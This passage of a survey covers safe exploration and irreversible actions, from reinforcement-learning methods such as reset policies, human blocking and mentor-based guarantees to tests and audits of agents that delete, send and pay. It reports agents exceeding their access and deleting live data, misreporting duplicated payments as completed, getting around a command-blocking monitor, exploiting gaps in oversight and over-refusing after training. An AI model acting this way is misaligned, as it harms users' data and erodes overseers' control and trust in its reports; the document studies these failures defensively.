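The settings in that test were less cautious than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues aimed to make each round safe rather than the whole run, and note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. An agent that used up a 2% allowance for failure in every round would have only a 13% chance of still being able to get home after 100 rounds.

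### Learning how to undo

Both methods need a good deal of prior knowledge. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces most of it with a second policy that learns to return the agent to its starting state. Before the agent takes an action, a program checks an estimate of how much reward the reset policy would get afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate is the probability of getting back.

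In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 meant a person had to reset the environment 78% fewer times, without lengthening the task. A simulated robot learned to push a puck with half as many manual resets as usual. In a task that involved running beside a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward.

But the number did not fall to zero, because the reset policy starts out untrained and learns from its failures which states are beyond recovery. Somebody must therefore be able to repair the damage while it learns. Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimates from different starting points, and suggest stopping the agent if any of them is too low. This makes the agent more cautious, but it may then explore too little.

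*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a similar filter that can be added to any policy. The filter estimates the chance that a recovery policy could get the agent back, and lets the agent act only if that chance is high enough. It learns partly from labels marking inescapable states, so it also needs somebody to supply knowledge that the agent can't safely collect.

All these methods evaluate an action by whether the agent can return to its earlier state. They would protect the database, but would also stop the agent from spending its budget on the purchase worth 20 unless somebody restored the money afterwards.

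### A person who blocks bad actions

The most direct form of help is a person who watches the agent and stops it in time. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with Atari games in *Trial without Error*. Two members of the team watched every frame of slowed-down games, for about four and a half hours per game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, they replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate their decisions and took over the blocking permanently.

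| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None occurred |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own barriers | None occurred |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents that received penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, even in the two games where the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. As its network continued to train, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A developer who relies on an impact penalty during training therefore has a reason to keep a separate block in place after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

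After 16 million frames, the Road Runner agent also found a gap in the blocking, a corner of the screen where the network failed to detect that the agent was about to die. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person must spend watching as

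$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed as examples for the network. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

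The more careful the agent, the longer a person must watch to see enough mistakes. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to find all the places where it can fall, and watching them would take at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggest first letting an agent seek out catastrophes in a simulation, so that the network gets its examples without real damage.

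In the experiment, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment without playing the game well. Some losses become unavoidable long before they happen. If an agent deletes the backup but leaves the original files, nothing seems wrong until a disk fails weeks later, and by then no action is left to block.

### An agent that calls for repairs

A person doesn't need to watch every step if the agent can tell when it is stuck. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise irreversible states, and the agent calls a person when the classifier classifies its current state as irreversible. The person resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has visited since the last call.

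Labelling takes little time because once a state is irreversible, every later state is too. The person can therefore start in the middle of a recording and keep halving the part that contains the change. A recording of 10,000 steps needs about 14 answers. In tests with simulated robots, the agent called for help about 100 times in three million steps, up to 15 times less often than earlier methods.

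After an irreversible step, the agent receives a reward slightly worse than any the environment gives, at every step from then on. Xie and colleagues prove that if the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the learned policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is how far the penalty is below R_min. In the backup example, with ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 120,000δ. Careful steps are worth 100 in total, so the bound rules out losing all of that only if the classifier's error stays below about 0.08% in every state.

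This kind of help also comes after the damage is done. "Irreversible" here means that the agent can't undo the damage but the person can, for example by putting a fallen object back on the table. The method reduces the repair work, but it can't protect a database that nobody can restore.

### Mentors who show what to do

A mentor helps before the agent acts, by choosing an action in its place. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a guarantee for environments with traps, which are sets of states the agent can't leave. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there, so it never takes the shortcut unless the mentor has.

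The mentor needs only to avoid unsafe actions and sometimes, however rarely, take the best one. The agent can then do better than its mentor by repeating the best actions and dropping the others. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero.

Plaut and colleagues object that this result covers only a limited number of states and of hypotheses about the world. In a small world, the agent can eventually ask about every state, but a real agent hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice, so it can rarely copy what the mentor did there. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, and updating the probabilities of many hypotheses soon takes too much computation.

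Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the agent request trial runs that start from its current state. Their bound depends on how much damage an irreversible action can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that in the worst case the agent may keep falling short and requesting trial runs at a constant rate forever.

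Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee to get a guarantee for much more complex worlds. Mentee never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it has only a limited amount to learn, it hands over control less and less often, and its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

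They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points of reward at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and collected more reward than its mentor, while three agents that explored by themselves fell into traps.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, it measures future reward from the agent's current state, so it still holds after a disaster. Second, although Mentee explores safely, it may enter a trap while pursuing reward because it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

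Cohen and Hutter (2020) addressed the second gap in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers a set of plausible explanations of the world and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. If it is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Like Mentee, it asks its mentor for help less and less often and comes to do at least as well as the mentor. Both are idealised agents that would need unlimited computing power, and their reward guarantees compare them with the mentor only from their present situation onward.

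### Carrying knowledge over between similar states

Plaut and colleagues give a guarantee that includes the damage from past mistakes and holds even with infinitely many states. At each of T steps, the agent sees the state and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take there. There are no resets, some states may be traps, and the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. The agent's shortfall is the reward the mentor would earn in T steps from the same start, minus the agent's own reward. If the agent soon gets stuck where every reward is 0, while the mentor would have soon reached a state with a reward of 1 at every step, the shortfall is almost T.

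The 2024 paper proves that in the worst case an agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. The agent must also be able to learn the mentor's policy, so Plaut and colleagues assume that this policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. They also assume either that the states are not too predictable or that the family is even simpler.

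Their other main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one state also works in similar ones. Each state is a list of n numbers, and π^m(s) is the mentor's action in state s. Write P(s, a) for the probabilities of the next state after action a. Then

$$\|P(s,\pi^m(s)) - P(s,\pi^m(s'))\| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

The left side is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, and the right side is a constant L times the distance between the two states. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, an agent in one state that uses advice meant for the other changes the chance of ruin by at most two percentage points.

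Whether an agent can safely carry advice over between similar situations depends on how the numbers describe those situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar, and a good description places them far apart. The same applies to two servers with nearly identical files, only one of which has a backup. A mentor may freely delete old records on the server with the backup but never on the other. If the description leaves out the backup, the agent will apply the first server's advice to the second and destroy the data.

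The proof turns an ordinary learning method into a safe one in three stages, called reductions:

1. **Fewer answers.** An ordinary method predicts the mentor's action and then sees the right answer every time. The agent instead asks on about k randomly chosen steps and learns from those alone. If the ordinary method has a shortfall of at most R(k) over k steps, the new one has at most (T/k)·R(k) over T steps.
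2. **Little damage.** Before it acts on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar state in which the mentor answered with the same action. If the nearest is more than a distance ε away, it asks. Otherwise a wrong prediction raises the chance of catastrophe by at most Lε. The total extra risk is at most Lε times the expected number of wrong predictions, and with a suitable ε it shrinks to zero as T grows.
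3. **High reward.** The same agent also earns nearly as much as its mentor. Part of its shortfall comes from reaching worse states, and the rest from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. After the shortcut, the mentor could earn nothing in Ruined either, so the first part contains the loss of all later rewards. Since one slip can spoil every later step, the shortfall can be up to T + 1 times the total extra risk.

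Because of the last stage, a low average risk is not enough. An ordinary method may keep making mistakes as long as they become rarer. If each mistake could be permanent, the total risk over the whole run must shrink.

The resulting theorem says that the shortfall and the number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and, for the shortfall, a factor of log T. This is less than T, so both averages shrink to zero. The agent comes to perform about as well as its mentor while asking ever more rarely. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier guarantee of this kind covered infinitely many states with traps.

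### How the guarantee weakens

As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the guarantee weakens. To have a past answer within 0.1 of every possible state, the agent needs about 10 answers if one number describes the state, 100 if two do, and ten billion if ten do.

The table shows the average per step that the formula allows, leaving out the constants and the logarithm. The same figure applies to the shortfall and to the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

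| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Average after a million steps | Steps until the average is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10^202 |

With 100 numbers, the theorem guarantees almost nothing in any realistic time. An agent could ask for help on 93% of its first million steps and still satisfy it. These are upper limits, so a real agent may do much better if the situations it meets are alike. The exponent comes from having to learn about a large space one place at a time, not from permanent mistakes. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can always recover.

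Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to keep track of a very large set of candidate policies, and it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. They expect that starting with recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Doing nothing when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too slow or too expensive to consult. Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that can abstain instead. At each step it sees an input and either does nothing, which earns 0, or follows a policy that works well on familiar inputs. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

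Caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution is not enough when every input is far from anything familiar. The agent then faces "Heaven or Hell" again, since acting may be disastrous and abstaining may waste every opportunity.

Between these extremes, the paper's algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, and only where past results don't show that acting is harmful. If the inputs keep coming from the same source, its average loss shrinks to zero. Like the guarantee with a mentor, this one weakens when many numbers describe an input.

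The model suits an agent that can always fall back on a careful step. But it assumes each input is independent of the agent's earlier actions, so it has no Ruined state. A developer would have to represent the loss of the database as a single large penalty and would need to know how large to make it.

### What the mentor must know

These guarantees ask different things of the person who helps.

| Method | What the person must do | What can still go wrong |
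|---|---|---|
| Blocking (Saunders and colleagues) | Recognise every catastrophe just before it happens, and know a safe alternative | The network that takes over misses an unfamiliar danger |
| Calling for repairs (Xie and colleagues) | Know which states the agent can't leave, and be able to restore them | Nobody can repair the damage |
| Kosoy's method | Take only safe actions, and sometimes the best one | The agent meets a state it has never seen |
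| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Never cause the feared event while in control | The agent causes it while pursuing reward |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Never set a bad precedent | The event has happened before, so the guarantee doesn't cover it |
| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | Act well in every state where the agent asks | The agent copies a mentor's mistakes |

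A mentor who takes over from an agent only needs to act safely, while someone who blocks the agent's actions must recognise danger in whatever it proposes. Cohen and colleagues point out that taking over can be much easier, because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions by never thinking of them, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one.

A guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor can't make up for a mentor who misjudges lasting harm. If the mentor takes the shortcut on the first step, they earn 5 and then nothing. An agent that does the same has no shortfall, so it succeeds by the standard of Plaut and colleagues' theorem.

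Even a good mentor may give bad advice in a situation they would never have got into themselves. Suppose an agent deletes a backup without telling anyone, then asks what to do about a full disk. A mentor who always keeps backups may give their usual advice, which is to delete the old files. To give safe advice, the mentor needs to know that the backup is gone.

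## Training and testing language-model agents that can delete, send and pay

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

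### What went wrong at PocketOS

Railway has published the most detailed account of the cause, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although the work required less access. Railway's web dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but its API carried deletions out immediately. The deletion also spread to the backups, which then looked unavailable.

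Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion was therefore reversible, but only by Railway, which has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody asked for them. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin described a similar earlier case, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a freeze that should have prevented any change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

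When the founder of PocketOS asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A language model can write such a confession whether or not it is true, so the confession is poor evidence about the cause. The published accounts show that the token was too powerful, the deletion took effect immediately and the agent did not follow its instructions. They don't show that preference learning, or any other part of the model's training, made the deletion more likely.

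### How lasting damage escapes the score

Training or testing an agent requires scoring each run, and all the common scoring methods can miss lasting damage.

| What the scorer checks | Damage that can escape |
|---|---|
| The agent's final message | Anything the message leaves out |
| The form of each tool call | A valid call that deletes the wrong file |
| A test of the finished task | Changes the test does not cover |
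| The final state of the system | A double payment that the agent later refunded |

The agent's final message is especially unreliable. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on payments, emails and other actions that can take effect even when the agent receives an error. When agents mistakenly performed an action twice, they reported the task as completed in 90% of cases. A rater who read only those reports would have approved most of these runs.

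Tests of the result can also miss damage. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) started agents just after an error. On AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 of these runs passed the task's original test, but 40 of them left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

### Comparing the system before and after

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that an agent supposed to renumber pages had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a similar task. A folder holds a handout and a file of lecture notes, and the agent passes the test if the handout's pages are numbered 1 to 40. The developer deducts 0.01 points for each tool call to encourage efficiency.

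In one run, the agent corrects the page numbers in place in 12 calls. In another, it takes five calls to build a new handout and clear out the old files, but the command that clears them out also deletes the notes.

| | Careful run | Deleting run |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of tool calls | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Score from the test | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Changes outside the task | 0 | 1 |
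| Score with 2 points off for each such change | 0.88 | −1.05 |

With the test alone, training favours the run that destroyed the notes. Without the charge for tool calls the two runs would tie, and training would have no reason to prefer either. Comparing the folder before and after reverses the order. The comparison has five steps:

1. Before the run, record a fingerprint of every file and database entry, including backups and access permissions.
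2. List what the task allows the agent to change.
3. After the run, and before a program resets the environment, record everything again.
4. Subtract points for each difference that is not on the list.
5. Keep a separate log of messages and payments, since refunding a charge does not undo the fact that it happened.

The size of the deduction matters, as with any impact penalty. The careful run scores higher than the deleting run if the deduction is more than 0.07, but the deleting run scores worse than doing nothing only if the deduction is more than 0.95. If the clean-up command deletes the notes only once in a hundred runs, the deduction must exceed 7 for the careful method to have the higher average score.

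Counting changes treats a lost temporary file like a year of lecture notes. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measure harm by what stops working. After each run, a program replays a fixed set of later events on the final state, and the harm is

$$H = \frac{\text{number of events that fail}}{\text{number of events}}$$

In one of their tasks, an agent looks after the certificate that lets a website accept secure connections, and the program then attempts 60 connections. They all succeed if the agent leaves the certificate in place and all fail if it removes or alters it. If an agent deleted the lecture notes, the events could be ten later requests. If three of them needed the notes, the deletion would have a harm score of 0.3. Deleting a temporary file would score 0. This method only finds harm to things that somebody thought to test, so it works best alongside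 the full comparison.

### What OpenAI trains for and measures

OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before certain actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a general policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that OpenAI includes in the model's instructions and each developer can adjust. In tests of whether they asked for confirmation when using a computer, the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions and important messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 for other actions.

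OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports test results with and without the confirmation policy. The tests used realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources that made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. Each cell shows how often the unwanted outcome occurred, first without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Destructive action | Unauthorised message | Unauthorised transaction |
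|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% → 0% | 15.6% → 7.3% | 33.5% → 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% → 0% | 10.6% → 6.6% | 24.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% → 0% | 12.9% → 8.4% | 38.0% → 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% → 0% | 1.7% → 1.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |

The policy prevented most unauthorised transactions by the older models but fewer than half of Sol's unauthorised messages. Without the policy, Astra did much better than the other models, which suggests that its training helped. With the policy, it still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these deliberately difficult tests.

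A harder test of data loss gave worse results. OpenAI put a user's changes in the agent's workspace and checked whether the agent overwrote them while doing its task. OpenAI had relied on extra instructions to make earlier models careful, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to preserve a user's changes without those instructions.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
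|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The last column is more useful, because an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on avoidance. The gap between this test and the workplace tests also shows that a rate of destructive actions means little without a description of the tasks.

OpenAI also describes a case from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol in which a user authorised the deletion of three numbered virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. Sol had treated approval for one deletion as approval for another, an error that would be missed by a rule that only checks whether the user has said yes.

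To estimate how often such misbehaviour happens in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. "Serious" means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The counts also include reversible actions, such as switching off monitoring, so they do not measure how often the models took irreversible ones.

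At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a company that gave it a thousand similar tasks a day would see a serious case about every day and a half, though OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from its customers'. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

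An outside check can stop some actions that training does not prevent. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. In a test that began just after such a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, while Astra did not try in any run.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

Tests in which an agent should always hold back make it hard to tell whether it holds back at the right moment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or contradictory records. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random whether to act can't average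 more than 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 65.4% of the others, while Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%. An auditor couldn't tell from the combined score alone whether to expect more damage or more needless refusals.

Agents carried out the action and then claimed to have refused in 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Explaining the problem afterwards doesn't restore the booking, so the passenger could be left with no flight.

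The models were hardly more cautious when an action would change something, refusing in 63% of the tasks that involved changes and 62% of those that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures that depended on something the agent found while working, the agent had already seen the warning sign and went ahead, so more checking would not have prevented them.

Checking can also do harm, because reading some information changes the situation. Opening a message, for example, may tell the sender that somebody has seen it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with a game in which an agent reads records and then travels back in time to change something, but whatever it has read remains true.

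In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that had only a 30% chance of being loaded onto its van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has already looked at a photo of the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Five models played 60 such stories, for a total of 20,520 rounds. In stories where one record was a trap, DeepSeek Flash read it 4% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 28%, GPT-6 Luna 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 56% and GPT-4o-mini 72%. A single reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Neither this reminder nor the same one placed under every record helped GPT-4o-mini, but the reminder under every record reduced the other three models' rates to 6% or less, and they still read the records they needed.

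The game is artificial, but the result suggests putting warnings in each tool's description instead of relying on one general rule. It also shows why an auditor should not assume that every read-only call is harmless.

### Paying twice

When an agent sends a payment and receives no answer, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the answer been lost. A careful agent checks for the payment before trying again. In Li's tests, leading models that checked first paid twice in only 0.5% of runs when the first payment was already visible.

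Looking doesn't help if the first payment is still on its way. Li proves that no agent can then be sure of paying exactly once:

1. In one possible world, the first request is lost. An agent that always completes the task must eventually send a second one.
2. In another, the first request arrives late, after the agent has sent the second.
3. Until the first request arrives, every check gives the same result in both worlds, so the agent sends a second request in both. In the second world, it pays twice.

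Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In these cases, the same leading models produced duplicates in 56% of runs, and in 74% when the network itself delivered a request twice.

The fix for duplicate payments belongs in the payment service, not in the agent's training. The service can accept an idempotency key, a unique label that makes it carry out a request only once, even if the request arrives several times. When every service in the test accepted such keys, duplicates across the models fell from 28% to 4%.

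### Repairing real mistakes and imaginary ones

Dokme and colleagues collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Such errors are easy to miss because the tool reports success. Twelve models then continued from just after each error with four levels of help: no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, and a description of the error with guidance on repairing it.

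A full recovery required the agent to fix the error, finish the task and avoid damaging anything else. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them what had happened. The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with repair guidance.

These figures partly reflect errors that no agent could fix. Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the errors had a solution and proved that 15 had none, but could not settle the rest. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully from 13 of 18 customer-service errors with a known solution. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 18 but never recovered fully. Where the researchers could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, it was the mistaken action itself, so noticing the error one step later was too late.

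Agents that are quick to repair mistakes can also damage correct work. Mao and colleagues tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent received a false complaint about correct work. In one task, a manager blames a website's certificate for a fault. The agent can see why the certificate is there but can't check the facts needed to judge the complaint, so it should leave the certificate in place and ask for evidence. One agent removed the certificate even though it had recognised that doing so would take the secure site offline.

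The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was right. Telling agents to follow a simple rule about evidence reduced false confessions. A gate in the software around the agent, triggered by signals from the benchmark, cut the harm by 74%. A deployed system would need its own source of such signals, so the same reduction may be hard to achieve.

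These results are another reason to distrust the PocketOS agent's confession, since agents often accept blame for things they did not do. They also matter for training on delayed ratings, because if a user wrongly blames an agent for a later problem, a low rating penalises correct work and may teach the agent to undo such work.

### Training agents on what their tools do

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to treat tools according to their effects. Each tool in their simulated office has one of four labels, and each label comes with a rule.

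| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure calculation | Working out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Moving a meeting | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Deleting an event or sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

The labels let a program check a run without a human rater. The program replays the calls and looks for unapproved destructive actions, repeats of actions that should happen only once, and changes made without reading the current state. In one set of tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B model deleted something or sent a message without approval 94 times.

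Training on good examples raised that model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used. But its habit of asking before destructive actions carried over only partly to new tools, because the model had linked the habit to particular tool names. Adding the labels to the new tools' descriptions helped a little.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried teaching the model from mistakes. One method, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of a good and a bad action without fitting a separate reward function. Neither this nor two methods that make bad actions less likely did better than further training on good examples alone. The models were small and a program generated the pairs, so the result doesn't settle whether human comparisons would help a larger model. But it suggests that developers should include many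 examples of agents asking at the right time, as well as examples of what to avoid.

Training on examples of refusal can also do harm. One model largely stopped using tools after it was trained on public data containing many standard refusals. It had looked perfect on tasks like those in its training, but its score on one part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing those refusals from the data brought the score back to 84.8.

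An external gate that blocks some of an agent's calls can also make the agent worse at its tasks. Kang and colleagues built a gate that rejects calls that look hard to undo, and it raised the average task reward in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. With the gate, their strongest agent's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so part of this loss may have been worth it.

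### An audit checklist

An audit should count missed harms and needless caution separately, because an agent can reduce one by increasing the other. When few actions need approval, an agent can easily ask too often. If 20 out of 1,000 actions need approval, and an agent asks before all 20 and before 5% of the rest, it makes 20 useful requests and 49 needless ones.

1. **List what the agent can reach.** Include every credential it could find, and give each tool a reversibility class for each way of calling it. At Railway, the same deletion had a delay in the dashboard but none in the interface for programs.
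2. **Test recovery.** Delete a copy of the data and restore it from the backup, using only the access that will be available after release.
3. **Compare the system before and after each run.** Do this before any reset, and keep a log of messages and payments.
4. **Plant things worth keeping.** Put unrelated files, unsaved work and items with similar names near the target of the task.
5. **Use pairs of tasks.** In one version the agent should delete, send or pay, and in the other a single detail makes that wrong. Report the results for each version as well as for the pair.
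6. **Check the order of events.** Count a refusal or a question as a failure if it comes after the harm.
7. **Check what the user approved.** The approval must cover the exact item, recipient or amount. Count missing requests and needless ones separately.
8. **Make the tools fail.** Delay or lose some responses, then look for duplicate payments and messages.
9. **Start some runs after a mistake.** Include mistakes that nobody can repair, and check whether the agent tells the user.
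10. **Make false complaints.** Check whether the agent asks for evidence before changing work that was correct.
11. **Try unfamiliar tools.** Run these tests with and without the confirmation policy, since habits that an agent learned with one set of tools may not carry over.
12. **Measure the cost of every safeguard.** Run the same tasks without it, and count the useful irreversible actions it prevents, such as a purchase that the user wanted.
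13. **Run enough tests.** If 300 independent runs show no harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over many tasks, even a risk that small adds up.
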